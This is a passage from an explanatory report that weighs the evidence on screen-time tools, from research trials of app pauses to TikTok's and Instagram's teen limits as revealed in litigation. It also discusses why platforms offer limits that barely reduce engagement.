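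Castelo and colleagues note that symptoms of depression improved by more than the average effect of antidepressants. But participants knew the study was about phones and well-being, and those in the comparison group knew they were waiting their turn. In drug trials, the comparison group usually gets a placebo, which removes much of the effect of expecting to feel better. Castelo and colleagues acknowledge that expectations may have affected their results. Expectations are less likely to affect the attention test, which showed the smallest gain.

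The study also reports that 91 percent of participants improved on at least one of the three measures, but this is less impressive than it sounds. In the comparison group, 47 percent improved in well-being, 52 percent in mental health and 46 percent in attention during the two weeks when nothing had changed. If the three measures moved independently, about 86 percent of that group would have improved on at least one. They probably don't, so the true figure would be somewhat lower, but still high.

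People may not need to give up their phones completely to benefit. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German experiment in which some people stopped using their smartphones for a week, others cut their use by an hour a day, and the rest carried on as before. The first two groups both reported greater life satisfaction and less depression and anxiety. Four months later, the benefits were stronger and more stable among the people who had only cut down. The study relied on participants' own estimates of their phone use, which are often badly wrong.

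### What happens after the first weeks

In the trial by Castelo and colleagues, the first group's screen time rose from 161 to 265 minutes a day once participants were free to use the internet again. That was still 49 minutes below their starting level, so about a third of the reduction remained two weeks later.

To study longer-term use, Haliburton and colleagues collected past records from 1,039 existing users of one sec, covering an average of 13.4 weeks each. Attempts to open the chosen apps fell steeply for about 20 days and then levelled off. People also became less likely to turn back when the pause appeared. The researchers suggest that users had stopped tapping absent-mindedly, so the remaining attempts were intentional. Several users described this change, but another had got used to waiting and wrote that "it doesn't stop me as much as it did at the start".

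The records don't show which explanation is more common. They also come only from people who still had one sec installed when the researchers recruited them, so anyone who deleted it after a week is missing. The long-run results are therefore probably too favourable.

About 27 percent of these users had at least one gap of more than two days in their records. Gaps most often began on a Friday and ended on a Sunday, and some users said they turned the app off for holidays or free time. Attempts to open apps rose sharply just before a gap, were high again when the person returned, and then dropped within hours. Haliburton and colleagues conclude that the effect of the pause does not outlast the pause, but that breaks do no lasting damage. A gap in the records could also mean that someone stayed away from the apps for a weekend, so the number of real breaks is uncertain.

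One way to stop people getting used to a tool is to keep changing it. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2018), in *Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition*, tested this with HabitLab, a tool they had built to help people spend less time on chosen websites. Switching between different obstacles reduced time on those sites more than repeating the same one, but it also led more people to uninstall HabitLab. Adding an explanation at the moment of the switch halved the attrition rate. But *Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021) found that HabitLab's users tended to choose easier settings over time.

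Attrition can reverse the ranking of two designs. Suppose a strict block saves an hour a day for people who keep it on, but only a quarter of those who try it do. The average saving across everyone who tried it is 15 minutes a day. If a gentle pause saved 25 minutes a day for people who kept it on, and four fifths did, the average would be 20 minutes.

### Where the saved time goes

In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, more than half of the time people saved on the restricted apps went to other apps on the same phone. Most studies of pauses could not detect such a shift. The one sec records cover only the apps each person chose to restrict, and the Danish trial measured only the apps participants had linked to the tool. A teenager who switched from watching TikTok on the phone to watching it on a laptop would still count as a success.

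The trial by Castelo and colleagues offers better evidence, because the researchers asked about activities on all devices. While the block was on, people said they spent less time than before on news, television, films and YouTube, and more time seeing people, exercising, being outdoors, reading books and pursuing hobbies. These are self-reports from people who knew the study's purpose, but the changes were large.

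A block on the whole phone may also prevent more substitution than a limit on one app. Someone who reaches their limit on Instagram can open another feed on the same phone, while someone without mobile internet has to find a computer. But this breadth is also part of what makes a full block so hard to live with.

### What separates the designs that work

The more successful designs either interrupt people before they start, as the six-second pause does, or change the phone so that people don't have to keep resisting it, as greyscale and full blocking do. The less successful ones give people information when they aren't deciding whether to use an app, or interrupt them mid-session but make it easy to continue. Strictness matters less than one might expect, because many app openings seem to be automatic and because strict tools lose many of their users.

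The best-supported claim is that a pause with an easy exit makes people open apps less often. An experiment that tested the parts of the design separately, a randomised trial and long-term records all support it. But all three used the app one sec or tested its features, and people connected with the app worked on all three. Riedel developed one sec, and Grüning is the company's lead scientist. Both worked with the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, although the authority recruited the teenagers and was responsible for the analysis.

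The ranking of the other designs is much less certain, because no trial has compared the whole range, from dashboards to full blocks, on similar people. Haliburton and colleagues cite a systematic review by Monge Roffarello and De Russis in which the average trial of such tools lasted 3.2 weeks. The early fall in one sec users' attempts to open apps took about that long to level off, so a typical trial would end just as the long-term effect was becoming visible.

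It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the tools. People who join these trials have usually already decided to cut down, and some would have done so with any method. In a 2021 trial, *A Mobile Intervention for Self-Efficacious and Goal-Directed Smartphone Use*, people who used a purpose-built app reduced their daily phone time, but by no more than people who followed an ordinary digital detox.

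## What happened when TikTok and Instagram offered their own limits?

The people in most of those trials had volunteered to cut down. A platform can test a limit on users who never asked for one and record how long they stay in the app. TikTok and Instagram both measured how teenagers responded to their tools. The most unfavorable results became public only after US states sued the companies.

### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

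In March 2023, TikTok announced a daily limit of 60 minutes for every account belonging to a user under 18. Teenagers who reached the limit could continue by entering a passcode, and they could also opt out altogether, according to TikTok's announcement, *New features for teens and families on TikTok* (Keenan, 2023). Anyone who opted out and then spent more than 100 minutes on TikTok in a day would get a message suggesting that they set their own limit. Only a parent could set a limit that teenagers couldn't bypass on their own, because they then need a passcode from the parent to keep watching, according to *New ways we're supporting parents and helping teens build balanced digital habits* (Presser, 2025).

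When TikTok tested the prompt, teenagers' average time in the app fell by 1.4 percent, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. These figures come from a complaint that Kentucky's attorney general filed against the company in October 2024. Kentucky had blacked out the passage, but the text underneath was still readable, and Kentucky Public Radio's *AG Coleman sues TikTok* (2024) published the figures. A judge sealed the complaint the day after Kentucky filed it.

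If every teenager had stopped at 60 minutes, the average would have been at most 60, a fall of at least 48.5 minutes. The prompt achieved at most about 3 percent of that reduction. The average includes teenagers who stopped before 60 minutes and never saw the prompt. But even if only half of all teenagers saw it on a typical day, and they accounted for the whole fall, they cut their use by an average of just three minutes.

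The limit was on by default, so low take-up can't explain the result. A likelier reason is that the prompt arrived in the middle of a session and users could dismiss it with a passcode. But the six-second pause in the Danish trial was no harder to get past, and teenagers there still cut their social media time by about a third. That pause came before they started watching, and they had agreed to take part in the trial. It is unclear from TikTok's test which of these differences mattered more.

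The 1.4 percent figure is TikTok's internal measurement, and the public knows it only through a litigant's summary. The news reports don't give the number of teenagers in the test or its length, so the true effect could be somewhat larger, or zero. It is also unclear whether TikTok compared two groups or the same teenagers before and after. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes the 108.5 minutes as use "beforehand", which suggests a before-and-after comparison, the weaker of the two methods.

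TikTok also puts videos in the feed that urge people to take a break. According to Allyn and colleagues, an executive called these "useful in a good talking point" with policymakers but "not altogether effective". That is one person's opinion, quoted by an opponent in court, and it comes with no measurement of the videos' effects.

TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. He said the company had voluntarily introduced default time limits and other protections for minors. In his published statements, he doesn't dispute the 1.5-minute fall or offer another figure. A Kentucky court later refused to dismiss the case, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can’t Scroll Past Kentucky’s Lawsuit*, but that ruling doesn't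 establish that the claims are true.

### The numbers TikTok published

TikTok had begun prompting teenagers to turn on its screen-time tools before it announced the 60-minute limit. In the announcement, Keenan reported a much more impressive result from tests of these prompts, a 234 percent increase in use of the tools.

An increase of 234 percent means that use of the tools was 3.34 times as high after the prompt as before it. TikTok did not give the starting level, so use could have risen from 1 percent of teenagers to 3.3 percent, or from 10 percent to 33 percent. The figure also measures how many people used a tool, and that number could have tripled without much change in the time teenagers spent watching videos.

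In 2025, TikTok added a "wind down" screen for users under 16. After 10 p.m. it interrupts the feed with calming music, and anyone who keeps going later gets a second full-screen prompt that is harder to dismiss. Presser reported, without giving a percentage, that "the vast majority of teens" kept the reminder on in the countries where TikTok had tried it.

Because TikTok turns the reminder on by default, that majority includes teenagers who value it, some who dismiss it every night and some who never looked for the setting. It would be more useful to know what share close the app within a few minutes of seeing the reminder, compared with similar teenagers who didn't see it.

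### Instagram's Take a Break

Instagram's Take a Break, by contrast, was off until users turned it on. It launched in December 2021 in six countries, including the United States. Users chose 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and after scrolling for that long they saw a full-screen suggestion to leave the app. They could dismiss it by tapping "Done", according to Digital Trends' *Instagram's Take a Break feature will nudge teens to spend less time*.

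Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, introduced the reminders in a blog post, *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online* (2021). He wrote that more than 90 percent of teenagers who set them in early tests kept them on, but he did not say how many teenagers had set them.

At a federal trial in Oakland in August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Instagram's owner, Meta, of misleading the public about the safety of its apps. The states' lawyers produced an internal document that put use of Take a Break among teenagers at 1.8 percent at one point, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Mosseri agreed that Meta had never disclosed the figure.

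George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's mental well-being team from April 2022 to February 2023, gave lower numbers. His team found that fewer than 0.165 percent of teenage users had switched the tool on and then taken the break, and a later review found the share was 0.2 percent. He also testified that about two in a thousand weekly teenage users adopted Instagram's tools against excessive use. These figures appear in The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*, which draws on reports from the courtroom.

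Quiet Mode, which silences notifications, had a higher adoption rate, 8.7 percent, according to an internal document cited in SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. Instagram had suggested the setting to teenagers who stayed on the app late at night, but Volichenko said it was hard to find. Quiet Mode is also less demanding than a break, because it removes some of the notifications that draw people back to the app but still lets them scroll for as long as they like.

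### What each percentage counts

Instagram's 90 percent and 0.2 percent figures can both be right because the first is a share of the teenagers who turned on Take a Break and the second is a share of all teenage users. If 200 of 100,000 teenage users turn it on and 90 percent of them keep it, 180 have the reminder and 99,820 don't. With the 1.8 percent figure, 1,800 turn it on and 1,620 keep it.

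| Figure | What it counts | Among whom | How the public knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | Kept Take a Break reminders on | Teenagers who had set them in early tests | Company statement |
| 1.8% | Used Take a Break | Teenagers on Instagram | Internal document shown in court |
| Under 0.165% | Turned Take a Break on and took the break | Teenage users | Testimony about an internal measurement |
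| 0.2% | Same, in a later review | Teenage users | Testimony about an internal measurement |
| 8.7% | Adopted Quiet Mode | Teenagers on Instagram | Internal document shown in court |
| 1.4% | Fall in daily time on TikTok | Teenagers in TikTok's test | Litigant's summary of an internal test |
| 234% | Rise in use of TikTok's time tools | Teenagers in tests of an earlier prompt | Company statement |

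One internal figure for Take a Break is about ten times another, and this gap is harder to explain. The larger figure, 1.8 percent, may include everyone who had the reminders on, while Volichenko's figures include only those who then took a break. If both described the same teenagers at the same time, about one in eleven of those with reminders on would have taken a break.

The dates may matter more. Novaknown's *Instagram’s Teen ‘Break’ Was Mostly a Reminder Nobody Turned On* (2026) cites an expert report from the litigation that put activation among teenagers at only 0.18 percent in the first half of 2022. If so, activation itself was very low in the early months, and the 1.8 percent figure is probably from later. Mosseri told the court that use had improved a good deal since the disappointing early figures. But he acknowledged that it was still in the low single digits before September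 2024, when Instagram made the feature the default for teenagers, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

A high retention rate can also be weak evidence that a reminder works. People who set a 30-minute reminder had no reason to turn it off if they rarely scrolled for that long or had got used to tapping "Done". They would still count towards the 90 percent.

### How take-up limits the effect

A tool's effect on total use depends on how many people turn it on as well as on how much it helps them:

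average fall in use = share who adopt the tool × average fall among adopters

The experiment by Allcott and colleagues gives a reasonable figure for the second part. Use fell by an average of 16 percent across everyone who received the time-limit tool, and 89 percent of them set a meaningful limit at some point. If the other 11 percent didn't change their behaviour, those who set limits cut their use by about 18 percent (16 ÷ 0.89).

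Suppose that Take a Break worked just as well for the 0.2 percent of teenagers who took it up. Total use would then fall by 0.002 × 18 percent, or about 0.04 percent, which is just over one second for every hour that teenagers spend on Instagram. If 1.8 percent took it up, total use would fall by 0.32 percent, or about 12 seconds an hour.

TikTok's weak prompt probably reduced overall use more than Instagram's tool did, because TikTok gave it to everyone. The prompt cut use by 1.4 percent, or about 50 seconds an hour. Instagram would have needed nearly 8 percent of teenagers to turn on a tool that cuts adopters' use by 18 percent to get the same overall reduction.

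The calculation assumes that adopters use Instagram as much as other teenagers. If they use it twice as much, the fall in total use doubles to about 0.07 percent. The 18 percent figure is generous, because most versions of the tool in the experiment were much stricter than Take a Break, which users could dismiss with one tap. A better design would have made little difference to total use without more adopters. Even if every adopter had deleted Instagram, total use would have fallen by only about 0.2 percent, or 0.4 percent if they had been using it twice as much as everyone else.

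### What Meta said in court

Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, pointed out that such a small share of teenagers still amounts to hundreds of thousands of people, and Volichenko agreed. At 0.2 percent take-up, 200,000 adopters would mean 100 million teenage users, which is possible for an app with 2 billion daily users of all ages. If each adopter saved ten minutes a day, together they would save about 33,000 hours a day. That is a good reason to keep offering the tool, but a parent who read that 90 percent of teenagers kept the reminders on, and took this to mean that most teenagers had them, would still be wrong.

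Stekloff also showed that Take a Break doesn't suit everyone who uses Instagram too much. A teenager who opens the app 40 times a day for three minutes spends two hours on it without ever seeing a reminder, because the earliest one appears after ten minutes of scrolling. A daily limit or a pause before the app opens would apply to that pattern. Low take-up of a session reminder is therefore weak evidence about how many teenagers want other kinds of help.

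Mosseri explained the low numbers differently. "Most teens didn't want it," he told the court, in testimony that The Jerusalem Post carried. He also said the notifications had helped, though much less than Instagram had hoped, and that the company had many other features for the same problem.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, called Take a Break "designed to fail" because most people never change such a setting and those who do can snooze the reminder. He compared it to an airbag that drivers have to switch on every time they get into the car.

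Take-up alone can't settle this disagreement. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, few participants were keen on limits at first, but most set one once a survey had guided them through the settings. Those were adults who had volunteered for a study, so teenagers on Instagram might well have responded less. Still, when people have to find a tool and switch it on, many more might want it than the 1 or 2 percent who use it. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* that Volichenko's team had wanted the tool on by default for younger teenagers, but that Meta refused because it expected usage to fall.

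When Stekloff asked whether a communication about the tool had been a sham, Volichenko answered that it was accurate and that his team had reached its goal, but that the goal was not ambitious enough. According to the expert report that Novaknown cites, however, Meta lowered its target for teenage adoption from 0.6 to 0.25 percent and then reached only 0.18 percent. The two accounts may refer to different goals. In either case, Instagram was aiming for so little use that the tool could hardly affect the average teenager.

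### YouTube's Shorts limit

The effect of YouTube's Shorts timer also depends on how many people turn it on, because adults have to find it in the settings, and it covers only part of what people watch on YouTube. As an invented example, if someone spends a third of their YouTube time on Shorts and the timer cuts that part by 18 percent, their total time on YouTube falls by 6 percent, or by less if they switch to longer videos. If one user in fifty turned the timer on and had the same 6 percent fall, the average fall across all users would be 0.12 percent. The Kentucky case concerns TikTok and the Oakland trial concerned Meta, so neither provides equivalent figures for YouTube.

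### Do Instagram's tools work as described?

Take-up matters only if the tool exists and appears when it should. In 2025, Béjar and researchers from the group Cybersecurity for Democracy checked whether the safety features Meta had announced for teenagers on Instagram met these conditions. Child-safety organisations published the results in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025).

Béjar ran the first tests in March 2025, and a fuller round with the researchers in June and July. They set up accounts for fictional teenagers, parents and hostile strangers, left the default settings in place, and tried to trigger each feature. They rated 30 of the 47 features red, meaning that Meta had withdrawn the feature or that it did not work well enough. Nine reduced harm but had notable limitations, and eight worked as Meta had described.

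Seven of the features concerned time spent on the app or compulsive use, and five of these got a red rating. The testers watched Reels, Instagram's short videos, for 45 to 75 minutes without seeing a suggestion to turn on Take a Break. They couldn't find Take a Break in the settings either. Late at night, they used several parts of the app without seeing the "nighttime nudges" that Meta had said would appear after ten minutes. They also failed to trigger the messages meant to steer teenagers away from a topic they had been looking at for a long time.

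The activity dashboard, with its daily reminder, and Quiet Mode both worked as described. But teenagers could not set a limit that would lock them out, because only a supervising parent could. A teenager who wanted notifications only for messages from friends had to go through 50 switches on ten screens.

The missing Take a Break setting is hard to reconcile with Mosseri's testimony that the feature became the default on teen accounts in 2024. Instagram may have merged it with another reminder. Teen accounts show a notice after 60 minutes of use in a day, and Meta's *Timeline of tools, features, and resources to help support teens and parents* acknowledges that the company has consolidated some features. If so, part of the tool's function remained, but the testers would still have been right that the feature Meta announced in 2021 was no longer there.

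The audit's test accounts can show whether a message appears, but not whether real teenagers stop scrolling when they see it. Some features may also depend on signals that new accounts lack, so a feature that did not appear in a test may still reach some users. The audit rated 64 percent of features red, but that figure does not measure how much protection teenagers lack, because it gives a discontinued minor tool the same weight as a serious failure. Several organisations behind the audit also campaign for stricter laws, although Cybersecurity for Democracy does not endorse legislation.

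Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the report misstated how the tools work and how families use them, and called some of its assessments "dangerously misleading", as Horwitz reported for Reuters. Reuters confirmed some of the report's findings with its own tests, but the example Reuters gave was about blocked search terms, not time limits.

Stone also said that teenagers with the new protections "spent less time on Instagram at night". Such a result would answer the critics because it concerns behaviour, rather than the number of tools or the share of people who keep them on. But he did not say how much less time they spent or with whom Meta had compared them. His statement would be true even if the drop was as small as the one that followed TikTok's 60-minute prompt, when teenagers spent a minute and a half less on the app.

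## Why do firms offer tools that could reduce engagement?

Social media companies sell advertisements alongside the posts people look at, so a time limit that reduces use costs them money. A company might still offer one for several reasons, and each reason would lead it to build and test the tool differently.

| Reason for offering the tool | What the company would be likely to do |
|---|---|
| To keep users who might otherwise quit | Aim the limit at people close to leaving, and check whether they stay |
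| To improve its reputation | Choose a tool that is easy to announce, and track press coverage and public trust |
| To protect itself in court | Have a tool it can point to, and describe it accurately |
| To head off regulation | Release the tool when politicians are paying attention |
| Because staff care about users | Choose the version that helps people most, even if it costs some engagement |

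A firm that wants to preserve its reputation, protect itself legally or avoid regulation has reason to offer a visible tool that hardly reduces use. Distinguishing these motives requires knowing when the company acted and what its staff wrote at the time. A firm can also have several motives at once. For example, an employee may propose a limit out of concern for teenagers, and an executive may approve a weaker version because a hearing is coming up.

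### When a limit pays for itself

Take a user who brings in V dollars of advertising a year, in proportion to the time they spend on the app. Without a limit, there is a probability q that they quit. With one, they stay but use the app less, by a share c. The limit also earns the company g dollars of goodwill per user, which here includes lower legal costs and less pressure from regulators. The company gains from the limit if

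qV + g > cV

The left side is the revenue the firm keeps because the user doesn't quit, plus the goodwill. The right side is the advertising revenue the firm loses in the capped minutes. Without goodwill, the condition is q > c, so the risk of quitting that the limit prevents must be larger than the share of use it removes.

The following figures are invented, for a user worth $50 a year.

| | Prompt that users can dismiss | Hard daily limit |
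|---|---|---|
| Share of use removed (c) | 1% | 15% |
| Advertising lost (cV) | $0.50 | $7.50 |
| Risk of quitting removed (q) | 0.8% | 3% |
| Revenue kept (qV) | $0.40 | $1.50 |
| Goodwill (g) | $0.30 | $2.00 |
| Company's gain or loss | +$0.20 | −$4.00 |

The prompt makes money even though it barely changes what people do. The hard limit keeps nearly four times as many users and builds much more goodwill, but it still loses money.

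The company could still profit from offering the hard limit to some users. If it could identify people with a 20 percent chance of deleting the app, keeping each of them would be worth $10, which is more than the $7.50 it loses in advertising. Outside pressure could also change the result. If the hard limit made a penalty of $50 per user ten percentage points less likely, the company would save another $5 per user on average, for a net gain of $1 per user.

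### What TikTok wanted from its prompt

According to Kentucky's complaint, the three measures of success TikTok chose for its 60-minute prompt did not include a fall in teenagers' screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", ABC News reported. If the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10 percent, TikTok planned to "revisit the design". The complaint also alleges that an executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved the feature only if its effect on the company's core metrics was minimal.

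The prompt reduced teenagers' average use by a minute and a half a day, whereas a 10 percent reduction would have been about 11 minutes. Zhu's condition suggests that the concern was lost use, although a company might revisit any change with an effect that large without planning to weaken it. Kentucky also alleges that TikTok did not try to make the prompt more effective after seeing how little it reduced use.

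Some employees described the purpose of these tools as keeping users. Allyn and colleagues reported that one project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and that another employee said the aim was to contribute to retention and the number of daily users. Six school districts suing TikTok, Meta and other companies say in a court brief, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), that TikTok's research had found many potential users stayed away because they thought the app was addictive. A time limit might reassure such people even if they never reached it.

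The timing of TikTok's screen-time features suggests a political motive. According to the school districts' brief, TikTok's government relations team was worried in late 2022 about growing criticism from American and European politicians, and urged the company to release a new screen-time feature quickly to relieve the pressure. The safety team proposed a hard cap for teenagers, while government relations wanted a default limit that teenagers could turn off, which is the kind the company released. Staff working on related parental controls had a deadline of 23 March 2023, the day TikTok's chief executive was due to testify before Congress.

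These accounts also show that some staff wanted to do more. When senior executives finally supported the parental controls, one employee remarked that they were "nothing new, sadly" and that the team had discussed them the year before. Political pressure seems to have determined when the ideas went ahead rather than prompted them.

TikTok also had some evidence that teenagers would accept a stricter tool. Half of the teenagers in its focus groups wanted a limit they couldn't ignore, such as one that shut the app. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, already had such limits on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. From 2021, Douyin allowed verified users under 14 only 40 minutes a day and shut them out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. It also added an unskippable five-second pause between videos for minors.

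ByteDance built a hard limit into Douyin, so it knew how to make one, but it may not have chosen to do so freely, because Douyin and TikTok operate under different governments. According to the brief, TikTok attributed the difference to approach in an internal document, saying that Douyin focused on addiction and TikTok on users' "agency". That approach is defensible in principle, since a limit that people can't lift also blocks use they would endorse. But agency is less convincing as the main reason for TikTok's choice, because staff also discussed the effect on usage and revenue. When usage dropped, executives asked by how much, and one document included a warning that even a few minutes less per user would mean fewer advertisements and a significant loss of revenue.

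The school districts' lawyers chose these quotations to win a case, and the public version of the brief has many figures blacked out, including the largest fall in use that TikTok would accept. After a hearing in January 2026, the court refused to decide one district's case in the companies' favour without a trial (*Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*). It found enough evidence for a trial but did not decide whether the districts' account is correct. TikTok disputes Kentucky's complaint, which quotes some of the same material.

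### What happened inside Instagram

One employee who cared about users was George Volichenko, the former Instagram data scientist. He told the court in Oakland that he returned to Meta in 2022 to "make a difference" after seeing how excessive social media use affected people around him (MLex, 2026).

Volichenko's team asked Meta to turn on Take a Break by default only for 13-year-olds joining Instagram, because members thought it unrealistic to ask for all teenagers. Volichenko testified that Meta refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable", Ortutay reported. These metrics covered how long and how often people used Meta's products. Volichenko said there was a lot of fear of large declines, because several levels of managers would have had to explain them to their superiors.

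Managers may not base their decisions on the whole company's profit. A limit on use might raise profit in the long run through goodwill and retention, but the manager has to explain the fall in use this quarter. Lower legal costs, if they ever come, appear in another department's budget.

When Volichenko raised the low take-up with his manager, the manager told him not to worry, because "the team existed partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits". This is the most direct evidence of a legal motive, but it is one former employee's memory of what one manager told him, and "partially" leaves room for other aims. Volichenko testified that he believed this explanation because of the limits on what his team could do and the guidance from leadership. He left in early 2023, about eight months before more than 40 states sued.

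In earlier trials, Meta defended itself by citing Take a Break as evidence that it had taken concrete steps to protect teenagers, according to MLex. But the tool offered limited legal protection. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* reports that Meta settled with 47 states for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, two days after Volichenko began testifying. The settlement might have been larger without such tools.

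The school districts' brief, citing internal documents, gives a similar account of the decision on Take a Break. Meta expected the opt-in version to have no effect on time spent or revenue, and predicted that more than 99 percent of teenagers would not use it. The team also planned to discard any version that caused a material fall in the company's main metrics. If the brief's quotations are representative, Meta chose the opt-in version even though it had foreseen the low take-up.

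An earlier tool shows how concern for reputation could lead a firm to keep a feature. By 2020, Meta's main response to concerns about excessive use was a display of how much time people had spent on its apps, which employees had found to be inaccurate. According to the brief, Meta considered withdrawing the display but decided not to, partly because the company would lose credibility with its mental health partners. A company mainly trying to help users manage their time would have had good reason to withdraw the display or correct it quickly.

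Project Daisy also suggests how little revenue Meta was willing to give up. In this 2020 experiment, Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, which Meta's researchers thought would make people less likely to feel worse about themselves by comparison with others. Advertising revenue fell by about 1 percent and time spent by 0.29 percent, according to the brief. Meta did not make hidden likes the default, but offered them as an option in 2021.

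Evidence like this can't show that the 1 percent was the deciding factor. Platformer notes that Meta has long called the study's results inconclusive, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote at the time that he was unconvinced a full launch would be positive. But employees who favoured the change complained that if even this change could not go ahead, they doubted any broad change meant to improve well-being would.

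### Mosseri's defence

Adam Mosseri denied that Instagram had stalled on Take a Break and said it had decided to "push forward with it anyway" despite weak demand, according to The Jerusalem Post. He also objected to judging the company by one tool, telling the court that there are "no silver bullets to problems like this" and that "we have to do many things that add up."

The argument has some merit, since a company that tries many tools will have some failures, and hostile lawyers will focus on them. But many small measures add up to a large effect only if at least some of them change behaviour. If the company discards any version that noticeably reduces use, launching more tools won't help much.

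Mosseri also called the early take-up figures "entirely moot", because Instagram made the reminder the default on teen accounts in late 2024. Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, replied that this came after the states had sued in 2023, Michigan Public reported. The lawsuit could have given Meta more reason to adopt the default by raising the legal risk of not having it. But the order of events alone doesn't prove this, since Instagram introduced the default as part of a wider redesign of teenagers' accounts.

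Volichenko agreed that Meta's public communication about the tool was accurate, which also helps the company because it weakens the claim that the tool was a sham. But this doesn't settle Meta's motive, since a tool meant to protect a company in court is more useful if the company describes it truthfully. The modest goal that Volichenko complained about is what we would expect if staff could help teenagers only as long as overall use stayed the same.

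The evidence from both companies fits a mixture of motives better than any single one. Staff proposed limits because they were worried about users, while legal, political and reputational concerns gave executives a reason to approve something. The companies then rejected stricter versions because of their likely effect on engagement. There is less evidence that they offered strict limits to retain users. TikTok's staff hoped that screen-time tools would help keep users, but neither company seems to have offered a hard limit specifically to people who were about to quit.

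### Competition and subscriptions

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2023) models platforms that each choose how addictive to be. In the model, a more addictive service is less worth joining, but users who join want to spend more time on it. Culverhouse College of Business' *How Does Competition Interact with Addictive Social Media Platforms and Their Users?* gives intrusive notifications as an example of an addictive feature.

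A platform without competitors has some reason for restraint, because people may not join if they expect a poor service. But Ichihashi and Kim find that when attention is scarce, competition makes platforms more addictive, because each can gain by taking users' time from the others.

Suppose a person has two hours a day for two video apps and gives each an hour. One app adds autoplay, which makes it less pleasant but harder to leave, and gains 15 minutes from the other. The other then adds autoplay too and wins the 15 minutes back. Each app has an hour again, but both are now less pleasant, and neither company can drop autoplay alone without losing time to its rival.

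If Instagram limits a teenager's time on the app and the teenager moves to TikTok, Instagram loses advertising revenue. The teenager may be no better off, so Instagram gains less goodwill to make up for the loss. This helps explain why Meta made some terms of its settlement depend on whether its rivals accept similar limits.

Ichihashi and Kim also consider a digital curfew, which reduces the total time people can spend on platforms. Platforms then have less to gain from being addictive, so their services may improve as well as take up less time. But platforms still compete for the remaining time, so the curfew works best when people have plenty of attention to give and platforms face little competition.

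If a platform earns only a fixed subscription fee, it loses no advertising revenue when someone spends an hour less on the app, so cV in the condition above falls to zero. Ichihashi and Kim find that platforms choose not to be addictive at all in a version of the model where such fees are their only revenue. In practice, a subscription company may still want people to use its app often, because those who rarely open it are likely to cancel.

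*Contract Design and Self-Control* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2004) shows that subscriptions also give companies other ways to profit from self-control problems. It models customers with present bias who only partly foresee its effects. For products that are enjoyable now and costly later, such as credit card spending, the model predicts that companies will charge more than cost for each use. It also predicts that they will make it hard to switch to a competitor and put fees late in the contract, because customers underestimate how likely they are to renew.

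A high price per use can attract people for opposite reasons. Someone who knows they overspend may welcome a card with high interest and no annual fee, because the interest discourages them from borrowing. Someone who wrongly expects not to borrow may choose the same card because they think the interest won't affect them, and then end up paying it.

Time limits could work similarly, although DellaVigna and Malmendier do not discuss them. People who know they will dismiss a prompt have reason to prefer an app with a hard limit, but those who wrongly expect to obey the prompt will be satisfied with it and may think better of the company for providing it. If most users are overconfident, the company can gain nearly as much goodwill from a prompt as from a hard limit, and lose hardly any advertising revenue.

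Neither of these models includes a platform that supplies its own time limits. A newer paper, *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026), comes closer by simulating how people use short-video apps, based on large-scale user data. It finds that seeing similar videos is a main cause of fatigue. The simulator is mainly meant to help reduce addictive use, and more varied recommendations did so in one example. But the paper also suggests that platforms could use the simulator to arrange videos so that adults keep coming back without burning out. A company that wants to keep users has good reason to prevent burnout, but much less reason to help someone who uses an app far longer than they would like without burning out.

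### When sending fewer notifications pays

The best evidence that firms can benefit from restraint comes from notifications. According to internal figures in the school districts' brief, half of Facebook's daily users on Android and a third of those on iPhones opened the app by tapping one. Yet in a year-long experiment that Doyle describes in a blog post, Meta found that visits fell when it sent fewer notifications, then gradually recovered and eventually rose above their earlier level.

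As Yan points out in *Push Notifications*, an unwanted notification may lead a person to turn off all notifications or delete the app, and the company then permanently loses a way to reach them. A short test measures the visits that extra notifications bring in that week but misses most of the people they eventually drive away.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sending fewer notifications immediately cuts visits by 4 percent but prevents the loss of 0.2 percent of users each week. After two weeks, visits are still down by about 3.6 percent, and a company that ends the test then will go back to sending more. After about twenty weeks the two effects cancel out, and after a year visits are up by roughly 6 percent. The longer test gives the opposite result because the drop in visits happens immediately, while the number of users retained grows each week.

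Some notifications don't increase engagement, even in the short run. Meta (2022) describes a change to how Instagram decides which ones to send. The usual method favours people who are likely to tap, but many of them would have opened the app anyway. For example, one user might open Instagram 80 percent of the time without a notification and 82 percent with one, while another opens it 10 percent of the time without one and 20 percent with one. The notification makes more difference to the second user, although the first is more likely to tap. When Instagram chose notifications by how much difference they made, it sent substantially fewer with no decline in engagement.

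Instagram later made its notifications less repetitive, for example by lowering the priority of those about the same person or kind of content. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that this significantly reduced the number of notifications sent each day and raised the share that people tapped. Visits can still fall when that share rises. If ten notifications each have a 10 percent chance of a tap, they bring one visit on average, while six with a 12 percent chance bring 0.72.

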